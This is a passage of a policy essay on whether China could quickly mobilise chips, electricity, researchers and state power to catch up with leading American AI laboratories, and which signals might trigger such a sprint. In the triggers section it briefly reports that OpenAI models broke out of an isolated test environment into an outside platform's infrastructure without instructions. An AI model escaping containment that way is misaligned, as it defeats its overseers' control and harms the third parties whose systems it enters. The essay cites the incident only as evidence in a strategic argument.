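| Share of those at sites worth connecting | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Speed left after mixing hardware | 60% | 70% | 85% |
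| Speed left after linking distant sites | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Usable H100-equivalents | 140,000 | 390,000 | 1.27 million |
| Compared with Colossus 2 | 12% | 35% | 112% |

In the pessimistic case, pooling the whole country's chips yields hardly more computing power than the ByteDance-linked site has by itself, so the government could get nearly as much by taking over that site alone. The middle case yields somewhat more than the three biggest sites nominally have. China matches Colossus 2 only if everything goes well at once. Colossus 2 is also just one American site, and American companies could link their sites too.

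In the middle case, commercial use and scattered sites make three-quarters of the chips unavailable, before counting any technical losses. A government that wanted a better sprint would therefore gain more by steering new chips to a few large sites in advance than by perfecting training across distant sites.

A sprint also involves a lot of work that doesn't require pooled computing power. Researchers test ideas on small models, and AI agents that write code or run experiments each need only a few chips. Scattered data centres can do this work almost as well as large ones. If the state took half the national stock of chips for it, that would provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This capacity may matter more than the size of the biggest training run if AI is doing most of the research by then.

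### Making, buying and renting more

Huawei's output in 2026 averages about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month. Cottier and Bye assume that four months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. If so, a follower sprinting for six months could use only about 150,000 H100-equivalents made after the sprint began, plus any already on their way to customers. In a year-long sprint, it could use nearly 600,000.

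Huawei would struggle to raise output quickly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. In Epoch AI's breakdown of this year's 1.5 million chips, about 750,000 are a model that seems to use slower, more ordinary memory. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

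The 750,000 chips with slower memory are designed for reading a user's prompt, the first stage of answering it, and are less useful for training. They make up over 40 percent of Huawei's computing power on paper this year. Epoch AI also expects the stock of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei also has no unsold chips to draw on. It has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

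Buying American chips would be much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also roughly double its present stock. But China could hardly count on buying them after the trigger, since Washington would have to approve the sale when it had the most reason to refuse. Beijing is limiting H200 imports now, and so giving up chips it might not be able to get later.

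Smuggling is harder for Washington to stop but poorly suited to an emergency. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, or 40,000 a month. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, but much of the trade is in small lots. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 250 chips per order, a buyer would need 400 orders to collect 100,000 chips.

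Chinese companies also rent foreign computing power over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, puts the amount at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The true figure is very uncertain, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* can only place it between 670,000 and 9 million.

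The forecast came out in October 2026, and the American government tightened its rules the next month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies can buy chips for those countries without a licence if the supplier reports the transaction.

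*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the limit on rented computing power at 12 million points on the American government's scale of processing performance, added up across linked data centres. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is low, at about 760 H100s. Online shops and social media companies may still rent more than the limit for their recommendation systems, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated aim is to prevent the training of advanced models.

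Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. This threat may not sway an operator that needs no more American chips, but most operators will want the next generation. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. A follower that planned to rent computing power for a sprint would depend on its rival's permission and on foreign companies that are now legally required to find out who their customers are.

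### Electricity and building time

China does have the electricity it would need. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy but well behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap in AI.

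China's plentiful power partly makes up for its inefficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the computers at the Horinger site use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a Chinese site with as much computing power as Colossus 2 would need about 2.4 gigawatts, not counting cooling. China adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year, so it could probably supply this, although it would have to get the power to the site.

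RAND cites construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants. If a sprint lasted a year or two, a chip plant started when the sprint was triggered would not be finished in time to help, and neither would most data centres.

China's reputation for fast building does little to change this. TechRadar's *They can build a hospital in a weekend* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the Chinese can do just that. Huang has an interest in how Washington sees Chinese competition. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later, in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. A similar building at Wuhu took about 550 days.

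The fastest known build is American. xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days in 2024. It saved time by moving into an empty factory and using portable gas turbines while it waited for a full grid connection. It could also buy all its chips from Nvidia.

In a sprint, China could copy most of this. It could take over a warehouse or a half-empty data centre near a power station, and Huawei currently produces 100,000 H100-equivalents in only about six weeks. But a site that size would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei makes about 290,000 H100-equivalents in 122 days, so a site larger than that, built in the same time, would need chips from existing users.

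### Why chips make a poor reserve

A follower could not secure enough computing power by buying chips early and storing them, because their relative value falls too quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A country that began the year with a reserve equal to 10 percent of world capacity, and bought nothing more, would have ended it with about 2 percent. To stay at 10 percent, it would have had to buy 3.6 times its original reserve within the year.

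Raw computing power grew more slowly, by 2.6-fold, because much of the gain in running agents came from newer chips that suit the work better. By that measure, the reserve would fall to just under 4 percent after a year and 1.5 percent after two. The chips would still do as much computing, so the reserve would remain useful for a fixed job such as reproducing a known model, but it would lose most of its value in a contest with a rival that kept buying chips.

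Storing chips would be especially hard on China, which is short of them, because Chinese companies would otherwise use every chip in the reserve. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the speed of an H100, and Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000. A reserve equivalent to a million H100s would therefore take about 2 million Ascend chips and cost about $40 billion. Huawei makes only 1.5 million chips of all kinds in a year.

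Chips in daily commercial use are a much cheaper reserve than stored chips. Customers pay for them, companies replace them as better ones appear, and engineers learn to keep them running. Suppose an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour. Taking a million of them from their users for six months would cost about $9 billion in lost rent, less than a quarter of the price of the stored reserve. The country would pay this only if it sprinted. The true cost would be higher, since businesses that depend on AI would lose more than the rent.

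The weakness of this reserve is that companies choose chips and networks to suit their customers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, which would form one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train models on them. The state could use them to run AI agents in a sprint, but it might have to rebuild the network between them for a big training run. It would also need the companies' cooperation and the legal power to take their chips.

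Power stations, grid connections and empty data centre buildings stay useful for longer than chips, often for decades, and take the longest to build. A hedged follower could prepare these in advance and add chips at the last minute. Inner Mongolia looks a little like this, since Trivium China reports that projects already operating account for only 7.46 percent of the region's planned investment in computing. However, the rest of that investment may exist only as plans, and Beijing has repeatedly warned local officials against wasteful construction.

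Memory might also be worth storing, because a shortage of it limits Huawei's output. China built up a stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory but has been using it for ordinary production. A government saving for a sprint would have had good reason to keep some back.

### How much computing power a sprint needs

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

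China can already manage a training run of 10²⁶ operations at one site, Horinger, which is encouraging for a late sprinter. Epoch AI rates Horinger at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed, and a large run might achieve 30 percent of that reduced speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 48 days. The state would not have to pool chips from all over the country or wait for new ones, and commercial users elsewhere would not be affected.

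The same fact suggests that something other than a shortage of chips for the final training run keeps Chinese laboratories behind. Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. A government can move chips between owners, but it can't requisition a method that its own researchers haven't discovered and American laboratories haven't published. If methods matter most, a sprint that doubled DeepSeek's chips might achieve less than its planners hoped.

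More chips would still help researchers find better methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories have to test many ideas to find the few that go into a finished model. Colossus 2 could carry out about 14 runs of 10²⁶ operations in the time Horinger took for one. A follower can therefore repeat a successful run much more easily than the search that led to it, so leaked methods and published papers are very valuable to it.

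Small training runs also leave the leaders room to expand. An American company that saw China begin a sprint could attempt a run ten times as large without waiting for a new data centre. Under the same efficiency assumptions, 10²⁷ operations would take about 34 days on Colossus 2 and about 480 days at Horinger. In the middle case, China's pooled chips would take around 100 days if the state had already collected and connected them.

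## Could a follower mobilise its researchers and its state?

A government can seize chips from their owners within weeks, but it can't acquire skill as easily. China trains large numbers of AI researchers, and its government has wide powers over money, electricity and companies. But nobody has shown that it could quickly turn rival laboratories into one working project. The nearest precedents are discouraging. Meta, one of the world's richest companies, spent over a year rebuilding its AI work and still trails the leaders. A secret Chinese programme to build the most advanced chipmaking machines had produced no working chips after six years.

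### Why frontier skill can't be stored

Much of a laboratory's knowledge about training large models is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and can't fully write it down. A published paper describes the method that worked, but it rarely lists the failed attempts or explains how an engineer could tell after two days that a run was going wrong.

When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours, according to its 2024 paper. Only three of all the interruptions needed much human help, because Meta's engineers had already written software to detect faults and restart the run. A team new to training at that scale would have to learn what breaks before it could automate the repairs.

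These skills also go out of date. If better methods account for all of the roughly threefold yearly fall in development costs, a team that returned after two years with its old methods would need about nine times as much computing power as a team that had kept working. Reading papers would help it catch up only on the methods that others had published.

A hedged follower therefore has to keep its researchers training large models, as an air force has to keep its pilots flying. Chinese companies already do this, but their researchers would start to lose the skill if the companies stopped doing large training runs and only adapted existing models for customers.

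### China's laboratories and researchers

China has an unusual number of organisations that can train a good model. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that are now developing their own models from scratch.

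Some newcomers have done well quickly. According to Gul, the phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Skill evidently moves easily between Chinese companies. But a cheap model can attract a lot of traffic without being close to the frontier, so Xiaomi's success is better evidence that China can produce followers than that it could produce a leader.

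China's supply of researchers also looks strong. Yu reports that half of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2025 were born in China. Many of them work in the United States, so the figure is better evidence of how well China educates researchers than of how many Beijing could call on. Chinese universities have also shifted student quotas and funding towards computing, engineering and related sciences. New graduates would be of limited use in a year-long sprint, because they would need training from experienced colleagues when those colleagues were busiest.

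China has tried to keep its experienced people at home. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and DeepSeek's parent company reportedly collected some employees' passports. Such restrictions protect secrets and make it harder for foreign companies to recruit. They also cut researchers off from informal conference conversations, where a follower learns things that never appear in papers, and may discourage Chinese scientists abroad from returning. A government would want these limits if it were preparing for a sprint, but also if it only feared leaks.

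### Many laboratories or one champion

China's many laboratories could be more useful in a sprint than a single national champion, depending on what the sprint requires. If they mainly lack a method that American laboratories have found, several independent searches may work better than one large search.

Suppose a champion with all the available chips has a 40 percent chance of finding the method in a year. Four laboratories with a quarter of the chips each would be more likely to find it if each had more than a 12 percent chance alone. At 15 percent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 48 percent. This assumes they fail independently, which is optimistic. Chinese laboratories read each other's papers and learn from the same American models, so they may all miss the same thing.

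Having many laboratories also protects a country against bad luck and bad management. Gul notes that China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed badly. A country that relied on a single champion could lose its option to sprint if that company lost its best people or chose the wrong design.

A champion becomes more attractive once somebody has found the method. Four laboratories that each train a model with a quarter of the chips will produce weaker models than one project with all of them. A champion would also have a single software system and a single management for the government to deal with. For a hedged follower, the best reserve is probably several laboratories with a tested way of sharing methods and chips in an emergency. Chinese companies already share much by publishing their models and research, but nobody has reported a rehearsal of sharing chips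 or unpublished methods.

### Meta's late push

In the spring of 2025, Meta was much like a hedged follower that had just reached its trigger for sprinting. It had money, plenty of Nvidia chips and years of experience with its Llama models. But it had fallen behind, and its new Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers.

Meta began by paying $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on superintelligence, O'Brien (2025) reported that June in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. By the end of the month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had named 11 top researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's research chief compared the losses to a burglary. Invezz's *Why is tech at war over AI talent?* (2025) cites a later *Wall Street Journal* count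 of more than 20 hires from OpenAI and 13 from Google.

The offers were very large, though their exact size is disputed. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* relays a *Wired* report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, which a Meta spokesman called false. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Meta's capital spending had also reached $17 billion in a single quarter of that year, most of it for AI infrastructure and data centres.

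Meta took about eight months to release the first model from its overhaul. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the "ground-up overhaul" to fourteen months before October 2026, or about August 2025. The first of the new models, Muse Spark, came out around April 2026. At that pace, a state with six months to catch up would have run out of time before releasing a new model.

By the autumn Meta seemed to have nearly caught up. In Artificial Analysis' early September ranking on its Intelligence Index, only two models, both Claude, were ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56 on the index, 2 points behind the leader and 3 ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026).

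A harder version of the index came out two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and a Google model came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can't have scored higher than that. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Later in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The Chinese models had lost ground on the same tests, which suggests that latecomers catch up first on the tasks everyone can see.

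The 21-point gap between Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2 somewhat overstates Meta's lag, because Muse Wonder is not Meta's best model and came out a month earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 also costs nearly four times as much per task. But price explains little of the difference, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at less than a fifth of Muse Wonder's cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 2 points higher than Muse Wonder, although Moonshot has a small fraction of Meta's money and much worse access to chips.

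Meta's experience is good evidence that money, chips and famous recruits aren't enough to reach first place within about 16 months. It also shows that they can make a company that has fallen behind competitive again, at least on some tests. Meta could hire directly from the leaders and buy the best chips openly, advantages that a Chinese sprint would lack.

Meta's 14 months are a useful warning about how long reorganisation takes, but they don't reliably predict how long a country would need. Unlike Meta, a state can order domestic rivals to cooperate, take chips already in use, and draw on its spies. Meta also wanted assistants for billions of users, so it wasn't putting AGI ahead of everything else. And its new team had to rebuild much of Meta's software before it could start improving models, whereas a Chinese sprint could start from several working laboratories.

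### What the Chinese state can direct

Chinese officials call their approach to big technological projects the "new whole-nation system". The original produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite, when the state owned the factories and employed the scientists. The new version has to work through companies. According to Johnson, the state builds computing centres, pays for research programmes and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance put breakthroughs to use on a large scale.

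The party's Central Science and Technology Commission ranks above the ministries and can set their priorities. The state's control varies by resource. Electricity is the easiest to redirect because the state owns the grid companies. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, steers new data centres towards eight hubs, many of them in the energy-rich west. But companies own many of the chips in those centres and employ most of the researchers a sprint would need.

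China's public funding for AI is spread across national, provincial and city governments. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) under the finance and industry ministries, which is less than half of Meta's capital spending in one quarter of 2025. Provinces usually have to add their own money to get a share. Cities also compete to attract AI companies with vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Hangzhou gives companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

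Chinese local officials win promotion through visible local achievements, so each wants a local AI industry. This spreads capacity across many firms and cities, when a sprint would need it concentrated. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly complained about this, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. American Affairs concludes that the central government hasn't yet settled on a single approach to AI, and that nobody has seen what Chinese industrial policy would look like if it did.

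Under China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature can declare a mobilisation when the country's sovereignty or security is under threat. The authorities can then requisition private equipment and premises, and call up citizens for defence service. These powers would plausibly cover chips, data centres and the engineers who run them. But declaring a mobilisation would alarm other countries, so officials would probably start by privately instructing companies that depend on the government's goodwill.

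Such instructions might work quickly on chips and buildings but would work less well on research, because an official can check whether a company has handed over 50,000 chips but not whether its best engineers are sharing their best ideas.

### The lithography programme

The best recent evidence of how fast the whole-nation system works comes from chipmaking. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. They cost around $250 million each, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

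*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Daily Sabah, reported that China had secretly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking machine in Shenzhen. The government began recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. The prototype was generating EUV light by early 2025 but had not made a working chip by that December. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

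The programme shows how valuable tacit knowledge is. Reuters' sources said copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers on the team, some of whom worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates are slowly building a record of such skills by taking apart and reassembling parts from lithography machines while a camera films each desk.

China has since announced more progress than it has achieved in production. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the start-up's device three to five years from mass production. The device in Shenzhen may be better, but experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to *China talks up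 EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

China has done better with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology, but it makes very few machines. Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own advanced DUV machines in the summer of 2026. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. Stanciuc (2026) noted in September, in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, that the leading Chinese machine also depends on German lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

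China's EUV programme has been fast by industry standards. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercially available chips, and China hopes to get from prototype to working chips in three to five. China has the advantage of knowing the technology works and having old ASML parts to study. An AI follower has similar advantages.

EUV is a harder test than AI in most respects. China started with no EUV machine, and a mirror for one takes months to make, whereas its AI laboratories are months behind and can test an idea in days. The EUV programme therefore can't be used to estimate how long an AI sprint would take. It does show that China's government can fund a secret project for years, recruit the right people and get a national champion to coordinate the work, though a sprint would require it to do the same in months.

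### The centralised project in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines China mobilising its researchers and its state. In the middle of 2026, China's leader decides that the country can no longer ignore the race to AGI and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies have to start sharing information immediately. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, a fictional company, and eventually move to a secure site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which also receives over 80 percent of new chips.

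The scenario described China's starting position well, but the government has not visibly done what it imagined.

| | *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | China at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power | About 12 percent | About 10 percent of what the world has added since 2022 |
| Lag behind the best American models | About 6 months | About 4 to 9 months |
| Laboratories | Sharing methods and starting to merge | Dozens of competitors |
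| Use of China's chips | Almost half work for one project | The largest known site has 4 or 5 percent |

A secret version of the project could exist, but it would be hard to hide while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba kept releasing strong models as usual.

Even in the scenario, China doesn't catch up by mobilising. The merger takes a year, the Chinese project keeps falling behind on methods, and in early 2027 Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model. The scenario is a story, not a forecast, but it evidently assumes that a centralised project would need stolen work to keep up. It may underrate China's companies, which have stayed about as close to the frontier as the fictional project without merging.

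### What mobilising would cost

A merger would end much of the competition that has kept China near the frontier. Chinese companies now copy each other's successes within months because they lose customers if they don't. Researchers in a single project would have less reason to hurry, and those from the losing companies might spend their time defending their old methods. Merging teams also takes up the time of the most knowledgeable people. The software engineer Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that adding people to a late project makes it later, since the experienced staff have to teach the new ones.

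A single project may also commit to one technical approach, perhaps the robot-based route to AGI that many Chinese scientists favour. Mobilisation can include more than one team, though. Asia Times (2025) reports that two Chinese teams were developing EUV light sources in parallel. Parallel work has a bigger drawback in AI, because two large training programmes would have to divide a limited number of chips.

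Political interference is already visible on a small scale. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but persistent technical problems forced the company back to Nvidia's and delayed the model. In a sprint, a delay of a few months could use up most of the time available. Officials may also hear only good news. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicising prototypes helps them attract money.

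Secrecy would also hinder the project. Huawei isolates its chip teams from one another, restricts phones for the most sensitive work and makes some staff sleep on site during the week, according to Daily Sabah. The same rules in AI would stop researchers from learning about methods that other teams had already tried. They would also cut the project off from China's other laboratories, which now learn from each other's publications.

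Secrecy might not last long either. The lithography project stayed out of the press for about six years, although Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020. In October 2026 a senior Huawei executive publicly confirmed that China was developing EUV machines (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). AI laboratories are much easier to watch, since developers around the world use their models every day and would notice if new ones stopped coming.

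Preparation could reduce some of these problems. Laboratories could agree on common software, practise a joint training run and decide in advance who would lead. In the earlier invented example comparing racing with hedging, preparation that added 10 percentage points to a sprint's chance of success would be worth 30 at even odds of decisive AI, twice the holding cost. But laboratories would have to prepare before the trigger, when companies would see little reason to share their methods with competitors.

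### What the United States could do

The American government has narrower powers, but it would need to move fewer people. Gul counts only three companies at the American frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each already has an experienced team and a great deal of computing power.

The United States' main legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, most of which Congress has to renew periodically. The president can use it to make companies accept government orders and fill them first, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. That could give one laboratory priority for chips or cloud computing. The act also lets competing companies cooperate under approved agreements, with some protection from competition law.

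The act's power to compel contracts excludes "contracts of employment". A president could therefore direct chips to a national project but couldn't use the act to make researchers work on it, and some might refuse or resign. In China, officials could bar engineers from leaving the country or call them up for defence service, but would still depend on their willingness to do good work.

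## Would the evidence arrive in time to act on it?

Before a follower can start a sprint, its officials have to see the evidence for one, believe it and decide to act. Then they have to gather chips and researchers and train a model. All of this has to happen before the leader's advantage becomes lasting.

Governments seldom recognize the importance of a development all at once. An analyst in one ministry may be convinced months before the leadership is, and the leaders may then spend months arguing about what to do. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, treats this recognition as a single moment when it predicts that China will have a clear path to competing "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", at least while American laboratories remain easy to steal from.

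### Adding up the delays

The table below gives a short and a long case, in months. The figures are assumptions, though most have some basis in past events.

| Step | Short case | Long case |
|---|---|---|
| See the evidence | 0.5 | 6 |
| Believe it | 1 | 4 |
| Decide to sprint | 0.5 | 3 |
| Gather chips and people | 2 | 8 |
| Train the model | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 28 |

In the short case, the leader announces its breakthrough and the follower's government takes over one existing data centre about the size of Huawei's at Horinger. The main training run takes 48 days, and further training and testing take another six weeks.

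In the long case, the leader says nothing for six months. The follower then takes seven months to believe the evidence and decide to act, as long as China's government took to issue its AI+ policy in August 2025 after DeepSeek released R1 that January. Gathering the chips takes twice the 122 days that xAI needed to build its first Colossus data centre. The engineers then train a larger model across pooled sites for about 100 days, but the run fails and they have to repeat it.

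Whether either total is short enough depends on how fast the frontier moves. If progress is fast, the 18 months in Gan's scenario of accelerating AI research are a reasonable guide. If it is slow, suppose the leader's advantage takes five years to become lasting.

| Progress at the frontier | Short case | Long case |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (18 months) | 11 months to spare | 10 months too late |
| Slow (5 years) | 53 months to spare | 32 months to spare |

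Even a clumsy government has time to act if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, the follower has to be well prepared and recognise the evidence early. A government that took a year to notice would have six months left, and its sprint would finish a month late even in the short case.

Even a sprint that finishes in time may not achieve much. If it only reproduces the breakthrough that triggered it, the follower in the short case ends up seven months behind. Chinese laboratories are already four to nine months behind without a sprint, because their engineers copy American advances without waiting for the government to believe in them. So a sprint has to aim well past the breakthrough that triggered it. A follower still seven months behind at the end of Gan's 18-month scenario is where the leader was at month 11. Because most of the gains come late, it has made less than 29 percent of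 the leader's progress in capability.

In the long case, 13 of the 28 months pass before anyone moves a chip, and those months are the easiest to save. A government could pay more people to follow American laboratories closely, agree in advance who makes the decision, and prepare a site while officials are still debating.

### Possible triggers

No single kind of evidence is both early and reliable.

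| Trigger | How early | How reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | Within days of a model's release | Low, because scores are disputed and say little about power |
| Cyber or military feats | Early for cyber if made public, perhaps too late for war | High once confirmed |
| AI doing AI research | Before most other effects | Moderate, because it depends on companies' own reports |
| Economic growth | Years late | High |
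| Sudden secrecy | Possibly before any announcement | Low by itself |

Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to collect, but VandeHei notes that there is no sure way to measure the gap between China and the United States, and that every new model resets the estimates. Developers may also start to hide what their models can do. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how a Chinese model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. One invented chart shows a newer OpenAI model scoring below Mythos at exploiting software flaws, as a joke about developers now having reasons to look weak. In the same scenario, a Chinese laboratory releases its model with the usual hype, and security professionals find out what it can do a few days later. Outside users are probably a better source than the developer's own charts, but they can only test released models.

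People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same results. After Washington decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that AI progress had plateaued. The models released in 2026 showed that it had not. An adviser in Beijing could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same evidence that winter, and would have seen no reason to sprint.

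A cyber feat is harder to dismiss, because it is clear whether a model got into a network. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI admitted that some of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal safety test and into the infrastructure of an open-source AI platform. A commentary in People's Daily stressed that the models had carried out the entire attack without instructions. The public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it, which an intelligence agency with the same model would not have done. Military evidence might also come too late, since the most convincing demonstration of decisive AI would be a war that the follower might already be losing.

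AI that does AI research matters most to a hedged follower, because it could turn a gap of months into one of years. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies report about it. In November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its amended prospectus warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Investors can sue a company that hides a known risk, so this is stronger evidence than an interview with a chief executive. But the threat of lawsuits also leads lawyers to list risks that may never materialise. Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter and takes fast progress very seriously, was still unsure two weeks later. *AI #195* says that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

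Growth statistics would settle the question for most finance ministries, but only after years of delay. In October 2026 the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in the Chinese policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that huge spending on AI had not made the wider economy more efficient. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports his argument that the gains are going to data centre operators and software developers while productivity in other industries stagnates. Jiang may well be right, but stagnant productivity is weak evidence about whether decisive AI is near, because AI that can hack or do research could shift the balance of power well before it spread to factories and shops.

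Secrecy was a good clue at least once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that work on a bomb must be under way. He was right, but the Soviet Union didn't begin a full-scale programme until after Hiroshima. Secrecy at an AI laboratory is more ambiguous, because a company may go quiet when it wants to protect its profits, wants to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, or has nothing impressive to show.

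Several weak signs can add up to a strong one. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that decisive AI is close, and a given sign is three times as likely to appear if it is than if it isn't. Seeing that sign should raise their estimate to 43 percent, and a second, unrelated sign of the same strength should raise it to 69 percent. But the signs have to be unrelated, and much of the evidence in 2026 came from the same two or three American companies.

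### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has tested how officials might react to this kind of evidence, although from the American side. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants met under a simulated National Security Advisor, assessed what the events meant for American security, discussed options their staffs had prepared, and recommended a course of action to the president.

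Each run had two turns. In the first, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In effect, China had switched from hedging to sprinting. In the second, a leading American company asked the government for direct support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it said was AGI.

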